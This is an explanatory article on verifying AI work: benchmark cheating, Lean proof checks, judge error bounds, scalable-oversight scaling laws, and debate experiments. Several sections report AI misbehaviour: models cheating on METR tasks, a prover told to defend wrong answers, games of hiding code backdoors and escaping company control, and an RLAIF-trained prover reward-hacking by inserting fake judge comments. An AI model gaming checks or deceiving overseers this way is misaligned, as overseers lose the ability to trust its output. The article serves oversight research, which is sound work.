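| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate, which counts every attempt the tests accepted, is at least 24 times the lowest, which counts only those METR also considered legitimate. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as robust. Few of its tasks are long enough to measure such high values precisely. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so judging a few attempts differently can change the estimate greatly.

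Even the lowest estimate may misstate the model's ability to do valid work. It would be too high if some cheating went unnoticed, and too low if the model cheated on tasks it could have completed honestly, since METR counts those attempts as failures. METR also thinks the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

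Tests can also make the opposite error and reject valid work. In its 2026 audits of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix problems in real software projects, OpenAI found that some tests did this. For example, a test might require a specific error message that the task description doesn't mention. In a protocol, rejecting valid work is called a failure of completeness, whereas accepting invalid work is a failure of soundness.

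A checker can reject valid answers or accept invalid ones, and these errors can cancel out in a score. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, and the tests reject ten of its valid solutions and accept ten of its invalid ones, it still scores 60 although 20 of the verdicts are wrong. The errors don't cancel out in training, because the model loses the reward for ten valid solutions and gains it for ten invalid ones. On tasks where the tests reject valid solutions, the model can earn the reward only by working out what the tests accept, and that skill also helps it pass other tests without solving the problem.

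Adding tests to a suite that accepts too much can help it catch more invalid answers, but each new test may also reject valid ones by checking for something the requirement didn't include. To reduce both kinds of error, a developer has to compare each test with the requirement, which takes much more work than writing more tests.

### What a Lean check guarantees

A machine-checked proof is the strongest certificate available for a mathematical claim. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Authors can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry" or add their own axioms, so a reader has to check that the proof contains neither. If it doesn't, and Lean itself has no bug that affects the result, the theorem follows from the standard axioms, no matter who wrote the proof or why.

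A model can't get an invalid proof past such a check by trying many times. If it submits a million faulty proofs, Lean rejects them all, and the attempt that finally passes is a valid proof. Lean has no equivalent of the 1% of accidents in the earlier arithmetic. But it readily rejects valid work, because a correct proof in ordinary mathematical prose doesn't pass until someone translates it into Lean's formal language.

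The remaining risk is that the formal theorem isn't the one people meant. Search can make this worse. If the model also writes the formal statement and is optimized only to get something accepted, it may produce a version that is easier to prove.

One safeguard is to specify the statements to be proved separately from their proofs. The system in *LeanMarathon* (2026) formalized two research papers on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and its input included a separate file of the statements it had to prove. It proved all seven target theorems and the lemmas leading up to them, 258 results in all. A person checking the main claims therefore has to read only the seven statements and the definitions they use, and can leave the rest to Lean. The public leaderboard run by Lean divides the work similarly. New problems go through a careful review, and software verifies the solutions.

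This safeguard covers the theorem but not the accompanying written proof. Bastounis and colleagues show this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof that used the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write the argument in Lean. That factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 while the original expression gives 1. The model instead wrote a correct proof using the right factors, and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that the translation had passed might conclude that the false proof was right.

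Such repairs are expected when a model revises its translation until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the result proves the theorem, but it can't compare the result with the argument the model started from. If that argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by replacing it.

The Navier–Stokes proof contains a larger discrepancy than the extra derivative. To bound the effect of pressure, the Lean version proves a different inequality from the paper's, by a different method, and the paper's inequality doesn't follow from it. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

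The Lean check is good evidence that the main theorem is true. But a mathematician who wants to use one of the paper's lemmas elsewhere, or learn its method, can't rely on that check and has to verify the written proof instead.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is in general harder than any computational problem, including deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. They reason that the meaning of a mathematical text can depend on facts that no program can determine. But this result concerns the worst possible texts, and ordinary papers may be much easier to translate. Their examples show that mismatches occur in important work, but we can't estimate how often from those examples or from the two discrepancies that researchers found by searching one long proof.

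### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, written by an unreleased model. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

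OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. Lean would reject a step with this kind of sign error, so formalization would have forced the model to repair the argument or give it up.

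The number of failed problems matters for results without a Lean proof. Suppose the model had no valid solution to about 3,600 of the 4,000 problems, and whatever informal check came before publication wrongly accepted 1% of its invalid attempts. About 36 false results would have got through, or almost one in ten of the 372 groups. The 1% is invented, and nobody outside OpenAI can estimate the real figure without knowing what the model tried and how the company chose what to publish. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland has asked OpenAI to also publish the unsolved problems. He told Scientific American, as Infobae reports, that he expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

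When a result has a formal proof, reviewers no longer need to look for faulty steps in that proof, but they still have to check whether the formal theorem matches the manuscript's claim and whether it is worth knowing. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician reported that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his own favorite problems.

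Novelty is another requirement that no proof checker tests. Scientific American describes a result by GPT-6 Astra that mathematicians first took for a breakthrough and later found less original than they had thought. Its key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Lean would accept a proof of the theorem whether or not its ideas were new.

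## How much error by the judge can a guarantee absorb?

A judge that often misses false claims can still support a strong guarantee if its mistakes in different rounds are independent. For example, if each check passes a false claim with probability 0.3, the claim passes five rounds with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.24%.

Now suppose the judge also has a blind spot, a kind of false claim that the check always passes, and 5% of false claims belong to it. The other 95% still pass each round with probability 0.3. The share of false claims that pass five rounds is then

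0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3^5 = 5.2%.

Further rounds shrink only the second term, so the total never falls below 5%.

| Rounds | False claims that pass, random errors only | False claims that pass, with a 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 33.5% |
| 2 | 9% | 13.6% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 5.0% |

The two judges look similar in a single round. A tester who measured a 33.5% error rate and assumed that errors were independent across rounds would predict a 0.42% error rate after five rounds, about a twelfth of the true figure. Running the check twice on the same claims would give a warning, because 13.6% of the false ones would pass both times, rather than the 11.2% expected if errors were independent.

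The 5.2% is also an average over a particular mix of false claims. A prover that always picks a claim in the blind spot succeeds every time, so the soundness error is 100%. If only half of its false claims are in the blind spot, about 50% of them pass five rounds.

A prover can often choose which wrong answer to defend, how to argue for it and where in the argument to put the error. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that language models acting as judges favor answers because of their position or length, or because they wrote the answers themselves. If a judge prefers long answers, the prover only has to write long ones. Training can also lead a model to exploit such a weakness without any intent to deceive, as with the mistakes in units described earlier.

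### Putting human mistakes into the bound

The theorems of Zhang and colleagues allow for a person who makes mistakes while checking. They use two numbers for each check. The first, q, limits how often the check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly. The second, c, is the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. A false claim fails at least when the person makes no mistake and the check catches the error, which has probability c(1 − q). The chance that it passes is therefore at most

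r = 1 − c(1 − q).

This formula makes the worst-case assumption that a check always passes when a person carries it out incorrectly. If a check misses 20% of false claims when carried out correctly, and a person carries it out correctly 87.5% of the time, r is 0.3.

The reviewer keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by r, and the reviewer rejects the claim if any check fails. The reviewer accepts once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim. With r = 0.3 and δ = 1%, four passes bring the score to 123, which is above the required 100.

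For a false claim, the score is multiplied by 1/r with probability at most r and otherwise drops to zero, so its average never rises above 1. A score that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 100 in at most 1% of reviews. The same argument proves that the reviewer accepts a false claim with probability at most δ however the model adapts its answers, which is the soundness theorem.

Human mistakes also weaken the guarantee for true claims. If the model gives an adequate answer with probability at least a in each round, the theorem guarantees that the reviewer accepts a true claim after K checks with probability at least (a × c)^K. In the example, this is only 0.875^4, or 59%, even if the model always answers adequately. To raise it to 90%, the person would have to carry out each check correctly at least 97.4% of the time.

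The soundness guarantee has demanding conditions:

- The limit q must hold against every prover, whatever it answers. A random choice among a complete list of requirements can provide such a limit.
- The limit c must hold at every point in the dialogue. It has to cover a model that gives accurate records but arranges them so that the person is likely to misread them.
- The reviewer must settle the values of c and the acceptance threshold before the review, and q before each round.

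The guarantee for true claims also requires that a correctly executed check always passes an adequate answer and that there are enough rounds to reach the threshold.

A blind spot violates these conditions. If the check can't detect a certain kind of false claim, q is 1 for that kind, and if the person always misreads it, c is 0. Either way r is 1, and passing the check provides no evidence. The theorem can tolerate a lot of random error, but not a kind of false claim that always passes. Zhang and colleagues add that a success rate averaged over people, rounds or tasks is not evidence for the limit c.

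### When several easy checks beat one hard check

Allowing for human error can change which check is best. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies two 20-by-20 matrices. The reviewer wants to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and reject a correct one at most 10% of the time.

Repeating the whole multiplication takes 15,600 arithmetic operations and exposes any error if the reviewer does it correctly. The example assumes that the reviewer does so with probability 93.8%, so a wrong product may pass 6.2% of the time. A simpler check multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. It takes 2,340 operations but may miss a wrong product half the time. With five such checks, a wrong product passes at most 3.3% of the time and a correct product passes at least 91.1% of the time.

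Five is the only number of checks that meets both targets. With four, the false-acceptance limit is 6.5%, which is too high, and with six, an honest model has too many chances to fail. The comparison with the full multiplication also depends on assumptions about how tiring each task is. If the full multiplication were half as tiring as assumed, its false-acceptance limit would fall to 3.4% and it would also meet both targets.

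In the conference schedule with 100 requirements, splitting the work doesn't help. If the organizer carries out 90% of checks correctly and wants a false-acceptance limit of 5%, the schedule has to pass 332 random checks. The guaranteed chance that a correct schedule passes them all is 0.9^332, which is less than one in a quadrillion. If only a fifth of the questions are random and the rest follow up on the dialogue, the schedule has to pass 1,663 checks in total.

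Nobody has yet measured c for people reviewing a model's claims in this way. The theorem gives a guarantee if human error stays within reliable limits, but someone has to establish those limits for each task.

### An unchanged language model as verifier

A developer could use a second language model as the verifier without training it for the role. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested this in *Trust but Verify* with *prover-verifier deliberation*. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five subclaims. The verifier then accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest subclaim, and the exchange can last up to 12 turns. The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

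On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the reported answers were usually right. The table covers chemistry (93 questions) and physics (86). The remaining 19 questions, in biology, are too few for a reliable comparison.

| Prover and verifier | Field | Answers reported | Reported answers that were right | Other answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Chemistry | 49% | 80% | 55% |
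| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Physics | 83% | 96% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | Chemistry | 16% | 100% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | Physics | 70% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | Chemistry | 45% | 100% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | Physics | 66% | 100% | 93% |

Sedoc and colleagues suggest that chemistry answers often depend on long derivations, in which a verifier can spot an invalid step without knowing the answer. But GPT-5.4-mini's perfect record in chemistry covers only about 15 answers, so the true error rate could easily be above 10%. More than 90% of the answers that Gemini's verifier didn't accept were correct.

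A simpler method did at least as well on average. When Sonnet answered each question eight times and the system reported only unanimous answers, it reported answers to 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. But repeated sampling can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. The deliberation protocol withheld eight of the 12 unanimous answers that were wrong. A verifier that fails in different ways from the prover can therefore catch some systematic errors that repetition misses.

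The results were much worse on 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields. Zhang and colleagues split the results by whether the prover's initial answer was right.

| Prover and verifier | Test | Wrong answers accepted unchanged | Right answers accepted unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
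| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On the harder test, Haiku was slightly more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one. Only 15.2% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 22.3% of those it didn't accept. This difference could be due to chance, but Haiku's approval was no longer useful evidence that an answer was right. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all.

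The stronger pair did better overall, but its results varied by field. In mathematics, 76.7% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 27.6% of the others. In engineering, 31.2% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 55.6% of the others, although there were only 25 engineering questions.

The calculation that shows the collapse requires known answers, although Sedoc and colleagues describe the collapse as a warning that doesn't need them. Without known answers, a user would have seen only that Haiku accepted 31% of the answers and rejected or challenged the rest, and couldn't have told that its verdicts had stopped being informative. Developers would have to test a verifier on similar questions with known answers before relying on it.

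These experiments assumed a prover that defends its best answer. Zhang and colleagues also gave Sonnet the correct answers to the GPQA questions and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6.1%). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defense, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%). The difference could be due to chance.

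Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes. A likely reason is that honest mistakes happen mostly on hard questions, where Haiku is also weak, whereas Sonnet, when told to lie, had to do so on every question, including easy ones. A prover that could choose when to lie would choose the hard questions, so the 6% and 9% apply only to these two sets of instructions.

### What happens as the capability gap grows?

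If a verifier becomes unreliable near the limit of its competence, the next question is how quickly oversight weakens as the overseen model pulls ahead. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with Elo scores, which chess organizations use to predict who will win a game. Each model received one score as an overseer, E_G, and another as the model being overseen, E_H. The overseer wins with probability

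1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The overseer has a 50% chance of success when its score equals the overseen model's. That chance falls to 24% if the overseen model is 200 points ahead and to 9% if the model is 400 points ahead.

The researchers then compared these scores with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They used these ratings as a measure of general ability. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was able enough to play, rise in a straight line, and then level off. The slope of the rising part shows how much skill in each role increases with general ability.

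| Game | Overseen model's task | Overseer's skill as ability rises | Overseen model's skill as ability rises | Predicted oversight success at a 400-point ability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge of an assigned answer | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers while eliminating them | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a flaw in a program that still passes its tests | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
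| Wargames | Escape a fictional company's control | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Success generally falls further as the gap widens. Debate looks much better than the other games only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. At a gap of 400 points, the judge is predicted to do barely better than guessing.

In Backdoor Code, more able models were mainly better at producing flaws that worked. Once a flaw worked, they were no more likely than less able models to get it past the overseer. The steep slope therefore reflects programming skill more than skill at deception.

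Engels and colleagues also analyzed *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Dividing the gap in ability into n steps makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. For example, suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game against an equally able model, skill in both roles rises one point for each point of ability, and the final model is 800 points more able than the first overseer.

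| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Oversight works best here with four steps, but it still fails two times in three. If the overseer had no advantage against an equally able model, each step would succeed less than half the time, and adding steps would make oversight less likely to succeed. The predictions at 400 points already use the best number of steps for each game.

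Those predictions go well beyond the data. The 14 models had Chatbot Arena ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points. A prediction for a 400-point gap assumes the fitted lines continue without leveling off. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and current models may have different slopes.

The games are also loose substitutes for oversight. The researchers prompted models to deceive instead of training them to do so, and the hidden flaws were often obvious to people. In Wargames, the models only described their plans, and another language model decided whether they had escaped. Engels and colleagues acknowledge these limits and note that errors at one step of nested oversight could affect the next. Elo scores summarize average results, so they can't reveal a blind spot that a better deceiver would find. The method is more useful for comparing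 how results on different oversight tasks change as models become more capable than for estimating the chance that real oversight will fail.

### When the debaters have to learn the judge's standard

The complexity theorems for debate assume that every question has a defined correct answer and that the debaters know how the judge decides. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that these assumptions leave out learning. Debate is supposed to train models, and a model in training has to work out from the judge's verdicts what counts as correct. It may never find a winning strategy, even if one exists. They also argue that a future model's advantage over people will probably come more from what it has learned about the world than from computing power.

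In their theory, each round has a new question. The prover proposes yes or no, the two debaters exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a set of possible judges that includes the real one, but not which one it is. They never see the correct answers. The theory counts how often the prover proposes a wrong answer.

Lechner and colleagues first let the debaters cooperate to learn the correct answers. They define the *debate learning dimension*, d, by examining every way the rounds could unfold. If the judge always follows its own rule, d equals the number of mistakes that the best deterministic debaters make in the worst case. If d is infinite, no deterministic debaters can keep their mistakes below a fixed limit.

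If the judge can depart from its rule in k rounds, then for some sets of possible judges, every learning method makes a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. A method that uses random choices never makes more than 16kd mistakes on average. The error rate in debate may stay several times higher than the share of rounds in which the judge errs, whereas in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label for each question, it can approach the share of wrong labels. With d = 10, the 16kd limit is lower than the total number of rounds only if the judge errs in fewer than one round in 160.

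A small example shows how the judge's errors can multiply. Suppose the correct answer is either yes to every question or no to every question, and the debaters have to find out which. Each debater makes one of two possible arguments, and for every question one of the four combinations, which the debaters can't predict, leads the judge to the wrong verdict. They see the correct verdict three times in four, so they soon learn the answer and make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions they debate.

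Now suppose the judge also gives the wrong verdict in a random third of the rounds, whatever the arguments. In the other rounds its verdict is correct with probability 3/4, so the debaters see the correct verdict with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 and learn nothing from the verdicts. They can only guess, so they are wrong half the time, even though the judge departs from its rule in only a third of the rounds.

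These are worst-case results, so they don't predict how often a language model trained by debate would be wrong, and the sets of possible judges that produce the worst case may not resemble real people. But the k misjudged rounds can fall anywhere, so the results cover systematic errors as well as random ones. If the judge has a blind spot on a fixed share of questions, k grows with the length of training, and the number of mistakes the model makes may keep growing too.

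Lechner and colleagues also find that competition can prevent learning. In the worst case, an opponent faces an argument it can't refute in every round and loses whatever it does. If training considers only this case, every strategy is equally good, including one that always helps the prover win. In one example, such an opponent leaves the prover wrong in at least a quarter of the rounds on average. Penalizing the opponent only for losses it could have avoided reduces this to at most 1.5 mistakes in total. In another example, even this penalty allows mistakes in half the rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

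They conclude that training with cooperating models deserves more attention. But their cooperating debaters both aim to find the correct answer. If both aimed to mislead the judge, debate would lose the opponent it relies on to expose a lie.

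## What have experiments with human and model judges found?

Most experiments on debate give the debaters information that the judge lacks. The usual source is QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long passages, many of them short stories. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. The experimenters choose a question and two answers, one right and one wrong.
2. They assign one answer to each debater, so one debater has to defend a false claim.
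3. Both debaters can read the whole story, but the judge sees only the lines they quote.
4. After a few rounds of argument, the judge picks an answer.

The experimenters compare debate with consultancy. In most experiments, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Some experimenters also ask judges to answer without any help. In other versions, the debaters have a tool that the judge can't use, rather than a text that the judge can't read.

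The hidden story stands in for a stronger model's greater knowledge. The judge really needs help, and the experimenters always know which side is lying. But the judge and the debaters differ more in what they have read than in how well they reason, and a judge who had time to read the story could usually answer the question. The judge can also trust the quotations, since the experimenters can check them against the text. One quoted line may settle a dispute about a story, but no quotation can settle whether a long proof is valid. In the physics debates of 2019, by contrast, the judge struggled to follow the argument.

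The judge also knows that exactly one of the two answers is right. When two models debate a new question, both could be wrong.

### The results up to 2024

Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind in 2022 and found no significant benefit from one or two turns of debate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, found a benefit when people debated each other, but not when GPT-4 debated. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success with models by selecting their most persuasive arguments. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a model to debate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weak model judges on mathematics, logic and science questions, where the judges could see everything the debaters saw.

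| Study | Debaters | Judge | Hidden from the judge | Accuracy with debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | People | People | Most of the story | No significant gain | No debate |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People | People | Story | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | People | Story | 78% | 80% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Models chosen for persuasiveness | Models and people | Story | Rose with more persuasive debaters | Lower with consultancy |
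| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Models | Weaker models | Nothing | Slightly above consultancy | Better than the judge alone for one judge in four |
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | Model trained to win | Trained model | Story | Rose as the debaters improved | No such rise with consultancy |

The debaters' skill at finding evidence explains part of the variation. GPT-4 quoted the story less than half as densely as people did. In debates, 35% of the material it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people.

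Debate's measured advantage over consultancy can also depend on the judge. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the model judge in an earlier study had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. When half the consultants are lying, such a judge is right only about 50% of the time, which makes consultancy look very bad. Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained their judge to give well-calibrated verdicts, and debate still had an advantage over consultancy.

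Most of the rest probably comes from the hidden text. When the judge can see the whole text, the debaters cannot reveal a decisive line and can help only by reasoning better than the judge. A replication, *Inference only debate experiments using math problems*, reached results similar to those of the 2024 Kenton study and found some evidence that judges favor debaters built on models similar to their own.

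### Averages hide how often the liar wins

Average accuracy means different things in debate and consultancy. In debate, one debater always defends the wrong answer, so the dishonest debater wins whenever the judge is wrong. An accuracy of 84% therefore means that dishonest debaters won 16% of the time.

The 74% average accuracy for consultancy combines cases with honest and dishonest consultants. Michael and colleagues report that dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. If half the consultants were dishonest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. Debate and consultancy differ by 10 points in average accuracy but by 24 points in how often a liar succeeded. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of the judges' errors in the human consultancies to consultants obscuring the relevant evidence. In debate, an opponent who has read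 the same story can quote that evidence.

The judges' confidence gave only modest protection against wrong verdicts. When they were at least 95% confident after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. The two best judges made no mistakes in 36 debates, but that record is compatible with a true error rate of up to 8%. The researchers could also identify these judges only afterwards.

### Contested and unfamiliar facts

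Later experiments tested debate on factual claims about the world instead of on stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two copies of GPT-4o argued over whether a contested claim was true, citing sources the researchers supplied. The judges recorded their opinion and confidence, questioned the debaters over three rounds, and then judged the claim again. Their initial opinions show whether the debate corrected a judge or the judge was already right.

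In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a similar before-and-after design with a more recent model and no hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. About half the human judges started with a false general belief about the subject.

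Debate raised the accuracy of the human judges as a whole from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The improvement under debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is low. Of the 92 judges, 38 were correct before the debate and 53 after it, so the true accuracy after a debate could be anywhere from about 47% to 67%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve.

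More confident judges were again more likely to be right, but a quarter of those who gave their confidence as at least 85 out of 100 were wrong. Majority votes in small groups did better than individuals, rising from 43.1% to 62.5%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when confident judges' votes counted for more. Discussing the debate before the final answer did not improve results.

Results for model judges were mixed. The table shows some of the judges to which the researchers had given no prior belief.

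| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had little room to raise their accuracy and much more room to lower it. That makes them poor stand-ins for a judge who doesn't know enough to answer alone. The small Gemma model is a better stand-in, and after debate it did no better than guessing.

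In another test, Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4, as the judge, to hold a false general belief. Its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after a debate but rose from 11% to 21% after a consultancy. When they gave it a true belief, its accuracy rose slightly after a debate and fell from 92% to 75% after a consultancy. This is probably because a debate always includes an argument for what the judge already believes, whereas a consultant who disagrees with the judge is unopposed. Other models behaved differently. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro started with a false belief, its accuracy rose from 4% to 20% after a debate.

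Using several judges helped only when the panel mixed different models. When seven judges drawn from several models discussed the debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of seven Sonnets fell slightly. In panels of identical models, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. This may be because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

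### When the judge can see everything

Programming and logic puzzles test whether a stronger model can help a judge reason about a problem they can both see. Early results were discouraging. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako let both debaters choose their own positions and found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Judges who saw only the proposed answers, without any arguments, did at least as well as judges under either protocol. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible, and the arguments made this worse.

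A simpler format worked better in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). One model proposed a solution, and a second copy of it, the critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the first model defended its solution without a critic. It always defended its own answer, so consultancy wasn't weakened by consultants having to argue for something they thought false.

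The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model infers a rule from examples. They scored judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed transcripts that ended in a correct verdict to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself.

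| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's gain over consultancy | Judge checked for itself, consultancy | Judge checked for itself, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | No significant difference | 82% | 31% |
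| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | No significant difference | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized what the critic said. Because there were only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat this pattern as a hypothesis. A developer could check both conditions before relying on a critic.

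Debate lowered the false-accept rate by 7 to 10 percentage points in the successful pairings without making judges reject many more correct solutions. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Adding rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged, so one independent criticism was as useful as a full debate and took less work.

Neither model in the debates in *When does debate help a weak judge* was trying to deceive the judge. The critic could agree with the solution, and both models could win. A reader objected that this sounded more like an assisted grader than adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it wasn't adversarial. The false-accept rate therefore measures how often the judge accepted a model's honest mistakes.

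### Debaters trained to win

A judge that judges ordinary models accurately may fail once models are trained to win. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, approximated such training by generating several arguments and keeping the one that did best. Criticism improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic against the prover added little.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model with and without debate. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge's verdicts supply the reward. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution eight times. In the baseline, the prover's reward was the share of those eight verdicts in its favor. In debate, the same model also played a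 critic that attacked the solution and received the rest of the reward. The judge stayed fixed during training, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the prover soon learned to exploit the judge. It adopted an authoritative tone, declared problems flawed and inserted fake comments from the judge or the critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these fake comments. Its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer.

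| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the true answers | 77.3% |

The gain in peak accuracy was small, but accuracy stayed near its peak under debate and declined in the baseline. That stability matters for tasks with no known answers, where developers can't tell when to stop training.

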